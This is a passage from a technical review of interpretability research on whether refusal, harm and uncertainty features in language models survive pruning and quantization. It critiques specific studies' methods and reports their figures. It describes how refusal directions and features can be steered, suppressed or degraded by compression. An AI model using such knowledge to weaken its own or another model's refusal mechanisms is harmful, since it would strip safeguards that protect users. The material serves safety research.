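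*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using directions instead of SAE features. Steering Llama 3 along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made it refuse harmless requests, but the two directions had opposite effects in a specially designed prompting task. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 (an angle of about 81 degrees) between the harm and refusal signals in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model.

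The harm signal seems to be active on more inputs than the refusal signal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared requests made in conversation with requests that reach the model through a tool, which models refused less often. A harm direction computed from the conversations still ranked a random harmful tool request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The harm signal was evidently active on many requests that the models fulfilled.

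Harm features can also fire on text that isn't a request. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared two SAEs for the same small chat model, one trained on web text and the other on chat logs. In the web-trained SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction often fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The most important feature in the chat-trained SAE fired on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The post attributes this difference to harmful instructions being much rarer in web text than harmful content in general. If so, a general harm feature is a weak candidate for premise (1), because crime and war are common topics in web text, and a feature for imminent refusal is a stronger one.

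### Graded, or silent until needed?

On clear-cut requests, the harm signal looks almost binary. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that the signal's averages for harmful and harmless requests in GPT-OSS were 5.01 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify only about 0.6% of requests. But a graded signal would also produce a wide gap if the test requests were all obviously harmful or obviously harmless, so this result doesn't show whether the signal is binary or graded.

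Experiments that alter activations suggest that at least the later layers respond gradually as the alteration gets stronger. Joad and colleagues added a safety refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B at increasing strength. The model refused 25% of harmless test prompts at a strength of 10, 59% at 30 and 99% at 60. Different prompts evidently needed different strengths, as one would expect if each started at a different distance from the refusal threshold. However, these alterations are artificial, so they don't show that intermediate values are common in ordinary use.

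SAE features offer a more direct test, but the usual way of finding refusal features conceals how often they fire. Joad and colleagues scored each feature *j* by

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{harmful and refused}) - f_j(\text{harmless and answered})$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of prompts in that group on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on 50% of refused prompts and on none of the answered ones scores 0.5. So does a feature that fires on 95% of the first group and 45% of the second. The first might be nearly silent in ordinary use, while the second would be active on almost half of all harmless requests.

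Joad and colleagues also looked at what the top features respond to and found that some were not specific to harm. One feature responded to requests about malware and requests to publish someone's private details, but also to harmless requests to transcribe a recording that the model could not hear. Such a feature seems to represent a request that the model should turn down, whatever the reason, and it would fire more often than dangerous requests arrive.

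Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core of features plus a longer tail of features for particular topics and styles, but they may have overestimated the size of the core. They listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features out of 16,384 for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. A feature that never fires always scores zero, so if fewer than 1,000 features scored above zero, the same inactive features could have filled the bottom of every list.

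The tail fits premise (1) better than the core does. A feature for harassment or for instructions on committing a crime should be active mainly on such requests, which are rarer than refusals as a whole. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant unless something suppresses earlier refusal features. Losing them would presumably have little effect on ordinary refusals, but it would matter if the main features were damaged too.

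In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) forced a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini to a high value on every prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 36.0%, although the model never refused a question. Forcing up a philosophy feature could do even more damage, so the loss is more likely a side effect of this kind of intervention than a sign that refusal features are tied to general ability and active all the time.

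### A "can't answer" signal that is on by default

The best-known finding on uncertainty contradicts premise (1). Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model declines by default, and features for known entities suppress that response. A question about a famous athlete activates these features, which turn off the "can't answer" signal. An invented name doesn't activate them, so the signal stays on and the model says it doesn't know. The model can hallucinate when it lacks the fact but the name is familiar enough to turn the signal off.

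According to the same post, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B and confirmed by intervention that they affect its answers. Those tests were only in English. In the post's own follow-up in Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong answer. The signal seems to track whether the model has an answer to give, even if that answer is false.

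"On by default" describes how the circuit is wired and doesn't by itself imply a high firing rate. If 95% of questions concerned entities that the model recognises, the "can't answer" feature would remain active after suppression on only the other 5%, and the features for known entities would be the common ones. Weaker suppression would make the model decline questions it could answer, while a weaker default would make it invent answers. A loss of caution after compression would therefore point to damage in the default signal or in whatever sustains it.

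The default also differs between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. Every question it declined was about something that happened after its training data ended. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier periods, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default, and that signs that a question is too recent apparently trigger it to decline.

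Qwen3-1.7B declined only 37% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, compared with 55% for Gemma 2 2B and 97.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei attributes the difference to how the developers trained the models after pre-training. A "can't answer" feature could therefore fire often in one model and rarely in another of about the same size.

Kazei's study also gives firing rates, measured at the last token before the answer. The SAE had 32,768 features, of which exactly 50 were active at a time.

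| What the feature seems to represent | Share of declined questions | Share of wrongly answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual opening of a refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff…") | 100% | 49% |
| Formal, official wording | 97% | 40% |
| Hedging about the present moment | 82% | 12% |

The opening feature looks like a graded signal that competes with other possible openings, rather than a switch that stays silent until needed. It also fired, though less strongly, on about half of the questions that the model answered wrongly. Its average activation was 268 on declined questions and 93 on wrongly answered ones. If the second average includes questions on which the feature was silent, its average when it fired was about 190. When Kazei pushed the activations towards refusal, the share of wrongly answered questions on which the model began with a refusing phrase rose from 10% to 50%, 97%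 and 100% as the push grew.

These rates would presumably be lower in everyday use, because well over half of the questions concerned recent events and Kazei wrote 330 of them specifically to elicit refusals. The refusals were admissions of ignorance, and Kazei did not test whether they share a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

The opening feature is not quite an uncertainty signal either. Increasing it enough to make nearly every answer start like a refusal led to actual refusals only 30% of the time. In the rest, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Kazei searched the SAE's whole dictionary for a feature that marks wrong answers and found none, but the SAE captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so the search could have missed one. If no such feature exists, the model gives some overconfident answers without ever having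 had a warning signal that compression could damage.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

A model can also express uncertainty without stating it, by spreading probability over many possible next tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of neuron that control this spread, which is usually measured by entropy.

Entropy neurons work mostly through layer normalisation, the step that rescales the activation vector before the model computes a score for each token. These neurons lengthen the vector in a direction that has almost no effect on the scores. The rescaling then shrinks the rest of the vector, which brings the scores closer together. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the rescaling halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens stay in the same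 order, but the output is less certain.

Token-frequency neurons move a model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. The study found that predictions come closer to these frequencies as entropy rises, which is sensible because common words are a good guess when the model has little information.

Both mechanisms can operate on any token, since every prediction carries some level of confidence. The study presents the second as a general-purpose way of regulating confidence, which makes these neurons poor candidates for premise (1). But they may still be active on only some tokens, and a correlation across many tokens doesn't measure how often they fire. They are also only loosely linked to safety, because a model can assign high probability to every word of "I don't know". Kazei found that the refusals of Qwen3-1.7B were fluent and assertive.

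### Rare per request or rare per token

Much of the disagreement over premise (1) may arise from counting different things. Kazei counts questions, and Joad and colleagues count prompts, each at a single position just before the answer. Perplexity and the Wanda score both average over tokens.

Suppose a typical exchange is 400 tokens long and a refusal feature can fire only on the four formatting tokens between the request and the answer. If it fires on all four in every request, it is active on one token in 100. If it does so in only one request in 100, it is active on one token in 10,000, like the rare feature in the earlier Wanda example. In a calibration set of plain web text, which has no such formatting, it may never fire. The same feature can therefore be common per request, rare per token and absent from the calibration set. For activation-aware pruning, its absence from the calibration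 set matters most.

Features that stay active throughout a refusal would fire on more tokens. O'Brien and colleagues looked for these by having Phi-3 Mini refuse to write instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the reply, and further tests narrowed these to five that affected refusal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly selects refusal features in Qwen3 models by how often and how strongly they fire during a refusal. This kind of selection shows how likely a feature is to fire when the model refuses, but premise (1) depends on how likely it is to fire in general. It is hard to find published figures for that, over either ordinary web text or chat logs.

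### Features that the dictionary misses

Even a careful count covers only the features that the SAE has found, and SAEs tend to miss rare ones. An SAE's dictionary holds a limited number of features, and using one for a concept that hardly ever occurs in the training data does little to reduce the average reconstruction error. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows how much the training data matters for refusal. It compared two SAEs of the same size, each trained on 400 million tokens. A single feature from the chat-trained SAE matched the refusal direction better than 32 features from the web-trained one.

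The choice of training text for the SAE mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat logs reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. The post covers only one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and text.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a larger dictionary of 65,536 features, trained on two billion tokens of web text. The researchers took the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the actual refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Adding the captured part to harmless prompts still made the model refuse about half of them.

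Those 64 features are evidence against the idea that refusal relies only on features that stay inactive until the model receives a dangerous request, because an SAE trained on web text can learn a feature only if that feature is active often enough in the text. Galichin and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes when existing features fire. Only 5 of the 64 were also among the top 64 for harmful requests in the original model. Firing rates measured before safety training may therefore be a poor guide to the finished model.

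The missing three quarters of the direction could consist of very rare features, or of common ones that the method failed to select. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, tried to capture rare concepts with specialised SAEs. Training SAEs on chat logs is a simpler approach with a similar aim. Without something like this, a study that follows SAE features through compression will tend to leave out the rarest ones, which are the subject of the hypothesis.

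Firing rates also depend on how a particular SAE divides concepts into features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the Paulo and Belrose study that Duan cites, found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. One SAE might have a single feature for all harmful requests while another has ten narrower ones, each firing a tenth as often. Uncertainty has the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features that indicated whether one kind of question had an answer transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

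### Which signals fit the premise

| Signal | Fit with premise (1) |
|---|---|
| Harm in general | Doubtful, because it also responds to harmful content that isn't a request |
| One particular kind of harm | Plausible |
| Imminent refusal of a harmful request | Plausible per token, uncertain per request |
| Backup refusal features | Good, but ordinary refusals may not need them |
| "Can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Poor if most questions involve unfamiliar names, better if few do |
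| Refusing opening in Qwen3-1.7B | Poor on Kazei's questions |
| Confidence-regulating neurons | Poor |

Only the entry for the refusing opening in Qwen3-1.7B is based on a measured firing rate, and that rate comes from test questions. The other entries are inferences from what activates each signal. Premise (1) is most credible for narrow harm features and for signals that appear only at the end of a request.

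## Pruning measured with retrained feature dictionaries

In March 2026, Borobia and colleagues published the first direct test of whether rarely firing features survive pruning. They pruned three small open models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and counted a feature as surviving if a newly trained SAE contained a similar direction. The features that fired least often were the most likely to survive. This appears to contradict premise (2) of the rare-firing hypothesis, but there is good reason to think that much of the result comes from how the study trained its SAEs.

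### The design

Borobia and colleagues pruned the models with magnitude pruning and Wanda, at sparsities of up to 60%. They trained new SAEs on activations from a middle layer of each original ("dense") model and each pruned version, using three to five random seeds per version. The seed sets the random directions from which an SAE's features start. The SAEs had 9,216 features for Gemma 3, 18,432 for Gemma 2 and 16,384 for Llama, with 64 active on each token.

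Two separately trained dictionaries list their features in different orders, so the study had to pair them up. It compared the directions that the decoders assign to features. Feature *i* of the dense dictionary, with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, matches feature *j* of the pruned one, with direction $\mathbf{d}'_j$, if each is the other's nearest neighbour and they point in roughly the same direction:

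$$j = \arg\max_k \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_k), \qquad i = \arg\max_k \cos(\mathbf{d}_k, \mathbf{d}'_j), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) \ge 0.7$$

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Borobia and colleagues then sorted the dense features by firing rate into five equal groups (quintiles) and calculated the share of each group that had a match.

### Rare features matched more often

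| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
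| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

The study also reports these results as ratios, which can mislead when few frequent features survive. For Gemma 3, the ratio is 225 at 50% magnitude sparsity and 5.2 at 30%, but the gap in percentage points is larger at 30% (61 points, against 22 at 50%).

Across 17 pruned conditions, the rank correlation between firing rate and survival was −1.0 in 11 and −0.8 or lower in 15. A value of −1.0 means that survival fell at every step from the rarest quintile to the most frequent one. If firing rate had no bearing on survival, all 120 possible orders of the five quintiles would be equally likely, and the chance of a perfect order in either direction would be 2/120, or 0.017. Because thousands of features are grouped into only five quintiles, no single condition can give a p-value below 0.017, however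 strong the effect. If two neighbouring quintiles swap places, the correlation becomes −0.9 and the p-value rises to 0.083.

The 17 conditions aren't independent, because ten use Gemma 3, four use Gemma 2 and three use Llama, and every comparison within a model starts from the same dense model. The 11 perfect orders are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from independent conditions, where chance would be extremely unlikely to produce them. A flaw in the method would also affect every condition, so consistent results can't rule one out.

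Borobia and colleagues also fitted a logistic model that predicts survival from a feature's firing rate $f_j$ and the sparsity *s*:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{survives})}{1-P(\text{survives})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log f_j + \beta_2 s$$

Both slopes were negative. The model's AUC was 0.796, where guessing would give 0.5. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random surviving feature above a random lost one. It hardly changed when the matching threshold was 0.6 or 0.8, so the pattern doesn't depend on the exact threshold. But the model only predicts whether a feature has a match, and can't show why some features have one and others don't.

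Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many features as magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. This fits the theory of perturbation energy. Gupte and colleagues found that pruning does the most harm in the middle layers, where Borobia and colleagues took their main measurements.

The theory also suggests that Wanda should favour common features over rare ones more than magnitude pruning does. The results in the table are mixed. The ratio of rare to frequent survival is smaller under Wanda in all four direct comparisons, as the theory suggests, but the gap in percentage points is smaller in only two.

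Borobia and colleagues use the lottery ticket hypothesis to explain the main result. This is the idea that a network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task on its own. Rare features might belong to specialised circuits inside the subnetwork that pruning preserves. Frequent features might be generic enough that the remaining weights can still produce them in a different arrangement, which would change their directions but preserve their function.

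### The seed matters more than the pruning

The main difficulty comes from the study's own control, in which Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same unpruned model from different seeds and only 1 to 4% of the features matched. Under milder pruning, 50 to 80% of the features in the unpruned model's dictionary had a match in the pruned model's dictionary, so pruning apparently changed the dictionary far less than changing the seed did.

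Borobia and colleagues attribute the high match rates to shared weights, since a pruned model keeps the original weights that were not removed. Shared weights cannot be the full explanation, because two dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same unpruned model hardly match at all. The dense and pruned dictionaries must have had something else in common that dictionaries from different seeds lack.

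The obvious explanation for the match rates is a shared starting point. If the study trained the dense and pruned SAEs from the same seed, feature 500, for example, started in the same direction in both dictionaries. Any feature that barely moved during training would then match, regardless of how pruning had changed the model. This is an inference from the match rates, but it is hard to see what else could produce them. The same seed might also have fixed the order of the training text, making the two runs even more alike.

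This problem has come up before. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* discusses a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose heard from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all of these SAEs had started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

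### Why rare features would stay near their starting point

A feature's decoder direction changes only when the feature fires. For one token with activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the slope of the squared error with respect to the direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{d}_j}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 = -2\,z_j\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

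which is zero whenever the feature's value $z_j$ is zero. Over a million training tokens, a feature with a firing rate of 0.7% gets about 7,000 such pushes, while one that fires on one token in 10,000 gets 100. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam make this difference smaller but don't remove it. The rarest features should therefore stay closest to their initial directions.

Two copies of a feature that start in the same direction needn't stay very close to it to match. If each ends up with a cosine of *c* to the starting direction, and they drifted in unrelated directions, their cosine to each other is *c*². They then meet the threshold of 0.7 when *c* is at least about 0.84, an angle of at most about 33 degrees from the start. The two copies could therefore count as a surviving feature even if they had learned nothing in common. With different seeds, they would start almost at right angles,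 because two random directions in Gemma 3's 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

SAE features stay near their starting directions for a surprisingly long time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 500 million tokens and compared its decoder directions with the initial ones during training. After 10% of training, the cosine similarities were still concentrated near 0.8, even though reconstruction quality had almost levelled off. At their batch size, 10% of training is about 12,200 steps, while Borobia and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps on Llama and 20,000 on the two Gemma models. The comparison is rough because the batch sizes and learning rates may differ, but it makes it plausible that Borobia and colleagues' features also moved slowly.

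Other signs suggest that the dictionaries were undertrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs of nearly the same design on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and used the same cosine threshold for matching. They found that 56.3% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs with other seeds, and only 1.3% reappeared in 5% of runs or fewer. They counted a match whenever any feature in the other dictionary was close enough, but in a check on GPT-2, strict one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same result. By default they trained on a billion tokens, or about 122,000 steps. By comparison, a match rate of 1 to 4% looks more like a sign of unfinished training than an unavoidable property of SAEs.

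The reconstruction errors suggest the same. On activations from models pruned to 50% with Wanda, the study's own SAEs left 28% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 3 and 38% in Gemma 2. The public SAEs for these models left less than 2.5%, although their developers had trained them on the unpruned models. SAEs trained on the pruned model should normally do better, since *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that SAEs from the original model did slightly worse on a compressed model than SAEs trained for it. Part of the gap could come from how the study rescaled the activations for its own SAEs, which changes what counts as variance.

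The order of the quintiles is the most telling evidence that the dictionaries in the pruning study were not independent. When dictionaries are trained with different seeds, rare features are usually the hardest to find again. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired least often tended to appear in only one of nine dictionaries, while those that fired most often appeared in all nine, though some fairly frequent features were also unique to one run. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured an average firing rate of 0.18% for features that almost never reappeared and 0.44% for those that almost always did. With independent dictionaries, this variation between seeds should have been enough to make rare features look fragile in the pruning study. They looked robust instead, as they would if the dictionaries had barely moved from a shared start.

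The starting point can't fully explain the result. A feature that never moved from its starting point would match under every kind of pruning, but the survival of the rarest fifth of features in Gemma 3 fell from 76.0% to 22.5% when magnitude sparsity rose from 30% to 50%. Pruning therefore affected the rare features, or at least the training of the SAEs used to find them. Rare features could still have some real advantage after correcting for the seed.

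At high sparsity, the numbers for frequent features are also hard to interpret. Their survival rate in Gemma 3 fell to 0.6% or less, below the match rate between two dictionaries trained with different seeds on the unpruned model. At that level, the method can't distinguish a destroyed feature from one that the new dictionary divides up differently.

A few controls that take little compute would settle much of this. Borobia and colleagues could compare each trained direction with its initial one, by quintile. They could also train the pruned model's SAE from a different seed. If the match rate then dropped to a few percent, the shared initialization would account for most of the survival they measured. Retraining on the *unpruned* model from the same seed, with the text in a different order, would show how many features disappear without any pruning.

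### How rare is the rarest fifth?

Even without the seed problem, the study tested features that are rare only by the standards of its dictionaries. Since 64 of Gemma 3's 9,216 features are active on every token, the average firing rate must be

$$\frac{64}{9216} \approx 0.0069$$

or about one token in 144. The averages for Llama and Gemma 2 are about one in 256 and one in 288. The rarest fifth must fire less often than the average, but the average alone doesn't determine by how much. The GPT-2 dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues gives some idea of the scale, because its group of rarely reproduced features still fired on about one token in 550.

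A refusal signal could be much rarer than the rarest fifth of features. The refusal feature in the earlier example fired on one token in 10,000, about 1/69 of the Gemma 3 average. If the rarest fifth fired at a tenth of that average, they would still fire about seven times as often as the refusal feature.

The SAE might also fail to learn such a signal. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with firing rates from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. The type of SAE that Borobia and colleagues used recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The trend across the quintiles is therefore weak evidence about features needed once in many thousands of tokens, because applying it to them means extrapolating well beyond the range in which the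 dictionary is reliable.

### Do the surviving features matter more?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether features that survive pruning have more influence on the model's output. They deleted one feature at a time and used the KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed. They called features "robust" if they had a close match after pruning and "fragile" if they did not. The effects of deleting robust and fragile features differed by at most 1.2%, and they concluded that surviving in this geometric sense does not predict causal importance.

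The null result may partly reflect how the experiment works. One common way to delete a feature is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus that feature:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

The output then changes for two reasons, because the feature is gone and because the reconstruction was imperfect to begin with. The second effect is the same for robust and fragile features. Suppose it accounts for 0.690 of the divergence in Gemma 3, and a robust feature adds 0.005 while a fragile one adds 0.006. The totals would be 0.695 and 0.696, the values that the study reports for this model. A 20% difference between the features would look like a difference of 0.1%. (Divergences don't add up this neatly in practice, but the problem is the same.)

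The size of the reported effects supports this suspicion. A typical Gemma 3 feature fires on about 0.7% of tokens. If we ignore any effects on later tokens, the divergence on those tokens would have to average about 100 to produce an overall average of 0.7, which is implausibly large. This argument fails if the study averaged only over tokens where the feature fired, but even then 0.7 would be a big effect for one feature.

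The reported divergences also tend to follow the SAEs' reconstruction error:

| Model | Variance left unexplained | KL, robust features | KL, fragile features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, dense | 36.7% | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 35.0% | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2, dense | 40.9% | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 40.2% | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2, dense | 35.6% | 0.497 | 0.498 |
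| Llama 3.2, Wanda 30% | 37.3% | 0.565 | 0.566 |

After pruning, both numbers fell in the two Gemma models and rose in Llama. Their rank correlation across the six rows is 0.83. Borobia and colleagues interpret the drop in the Gemma models as a sign that pruning spreads information over more features, so that each one matters less. A change in reconstruction error would be a simpler explanation, although in Gemma 3 that error changed by less than two percentage points, which seems too little to explain the drop.

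The standard remedy is to add back whatever the SAE fails to model, so that the only change is the deleted feature:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - z_j\mathbf{d}_j + (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} - z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) uses this approach to edit features in quantized activations. If the researcher selects no features, the activation is unchanged, so reconstruction error can't affect the result. Borobia and colleagues don't describe such a correction.

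A fair comparison would also have to account for firing rates, because robust features are mostly rare and a rare feature affects fewer tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues dealt with a similar imbalance by deleting four times as many of the rarer features. Even so, deleting features that seldom reappeared across seeds harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting reproducible ones. Reproducibility across seeds isn't the same as surviving pruning, but the result shows that deletion tests can detect large differences between groups of features.

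If the null result is correct, the main finding is weaker evidence about safety. A rare feature could keep its direction in the dictionary but lose its effect on the output, and refusals depend on that effect.

### Limits, and the advice on safety features

Borobia and colleagues acknowledge the low match rates between seeds and warn that another seed might give a different set of robust features. They also pruned each model once, without retraining it, and used passages of only 256 tokens. The unpruned Gemma 2 had a perplexity of 410, which they attribute partly to the short passages. That figure is so high that the model may also have been run incorrectly, in which case its firing rates may not reflect normal use.

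Another limit is that all three models are small, with one to two billion parameters. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled the parts of a model that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, then measured how much the rest of the network compensated. For damage of the same size, a model with 410 million parameters compensated fully, while about three quarters of the loss remained in one with 12 billion. Most of the drop in compensation by other attention heads came between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, close to the sizes that Borobia and colleagues studied. The experiment covers only one simple ability, but it suggests that damage a small model tolerates could matter more in a large one. Deleting a single feature from a small model may therefore understate that feature's importance.

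The study recommends checking the firing rates of safety-relevant features before pruning, because rare ones are much more likely to survive, but its data don't justify treating a low firing rate as reassurance. None of its five research questions concerns refusals or other safety behaviour, and its own causal test found no link between survival and importance. Even if the survival figures are taken at face value, the rarest fifth lost about three quarters of its features in two of the nine conditions in the table.

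Replications with independent seeds are hard to find. Gupte and colleagues avoided the seed problem by keeping their SAEs fixed, but they scored each dictionary as a whole and didn't compare rare features with frequent ones. Duan also kept the dictionary fixed and reports an effect in the same direction for quantization.

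## Quantization and pruning measured with a fixed feature dictionary

Borobia and colleagues trained a new SAE for every pruned model, so the tool they used to measure features changed along with the model. A researcher can instead train one SAE on the original model and keep it fixed. The researcher then runs the original and compressed models on the same tokens, passes both sets of activations through that SAE, and checks whether each feature still responds to the same tokens.

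Duan's June 2026 study of quantization does this with a Pearson correlation. If $x_t$ is the value of feature *j* on token *t* in the original model, and $y_t$ is its value in the compressed one, the score is

$$c_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}$$

where cov, the covariance, multiplies each value's distance from its own mean by the other's and averages the products over all tokens, and sd is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the two sets of values rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Duan counts a feature as surviving above 0.9, as degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged below 0.5.

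### What a fixed dictionary can detect

With a fixed SAE, each feature is the same direction in both runs, so features don't need to be matched and random seeds add no variation. When Duan compared the uncompressed Pythia-70M with itself, every feature survived with a correlation of 1. Borobia and colleagues had no such clean baseline, because changing only the seed replaced nearly all the features in their dictionary.

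Retraining is a particular problem for the kind of SAE they used, which keeps only a fixed number of top scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that this kind depends more on the seed than an older design does. Gerasimov and colleagues add that features that don't reappear can still reflect a small subspace that every run recovers but divides up differently. A feature can therefore disappear from a retrained dictionary even if the model hasn't changed in what it represents.

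A different weakness of a fixed dictionary is that it can't distinguish a feature that has vanished from one that has moved. If compression rotates a feature's direction by 37 degrees, the old encoder measures the feature 20% too low and picks up more of its neighbours. A new SAE might find the feature in its new direction, while the old one would make it look degraded.

For the compression methods discussed here, the old SAE's result is arguably the more relevant one. The later layers aren't retrained after pruning or rounding, so they still read activations along roughly the old directions. They therefore also lose part of the signal from a feature whose direction has changed.

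The correlation is also limited because it ignores scale. If a refusal feature's activation fell from 10 to 5 on every harmful prompt and stayed at zero elsewhere, its score would be a perfect 1. But the model might stop refusing if the weaker signal no longer outweighed its tendency to answer.

### How well the old dictionary fits

Readings from the original model's SAE would mean little if compression changed the activations so much that the SAE no longer described them. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) tested this on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B after Wanda had removed half their weights. In Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. An SAE trained from scratch on the pruned model explained 88.3%.

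The gap was wider for the separate outputs of a layer's attention part (80.2% against 85.9%) and feed-forward part (63.1% against 75.0%). The residual stream, where Duan took all measurements, is therefore the safest place to use an old SAE. Retraining wasn't a clear improvement even there, because replacing the pruned model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss from 3.125 to 3.234 with the old SAE and to 3.297 with the new one.

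*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, found a similar result for quantization. In Gemma 3 4B, the original SAE left 0.35% of the variance unexplained before compression and 0.38% at both eight and four bits. In Gemma 3 12B, the share was 0.42% before compression, 0.41% at eight bits and 0.44% at four.

These figures show that the old features can still describe the compressed activations, but not that the same features describe the same tokens. The unexplained share compares each compressed activation with its own reconstruction, not with the original activation. If rounding made a token switch from one feature to another, the reconstruction could be just as good as before. The post lists comparing individual features as the next step.

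### What Duan found

Duan tested Pythia-70M on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and Gemma 2 2B on about 500,000, using plain round-to-nearest quantization and public SAEs for a single layer of each model. The percentages of surviving features include only features that fired on more than one token in 1,000.

| Bits | Gemma features surviving | Gemma perplexity | Pythia features surviving | Pythia perplexity |
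|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371% |

Most features lost accuracy gradually. At six bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had degraded, but none had fallen below 0.5. The share below 0.5 reached 5.9% at five bits and 54.7% at four.

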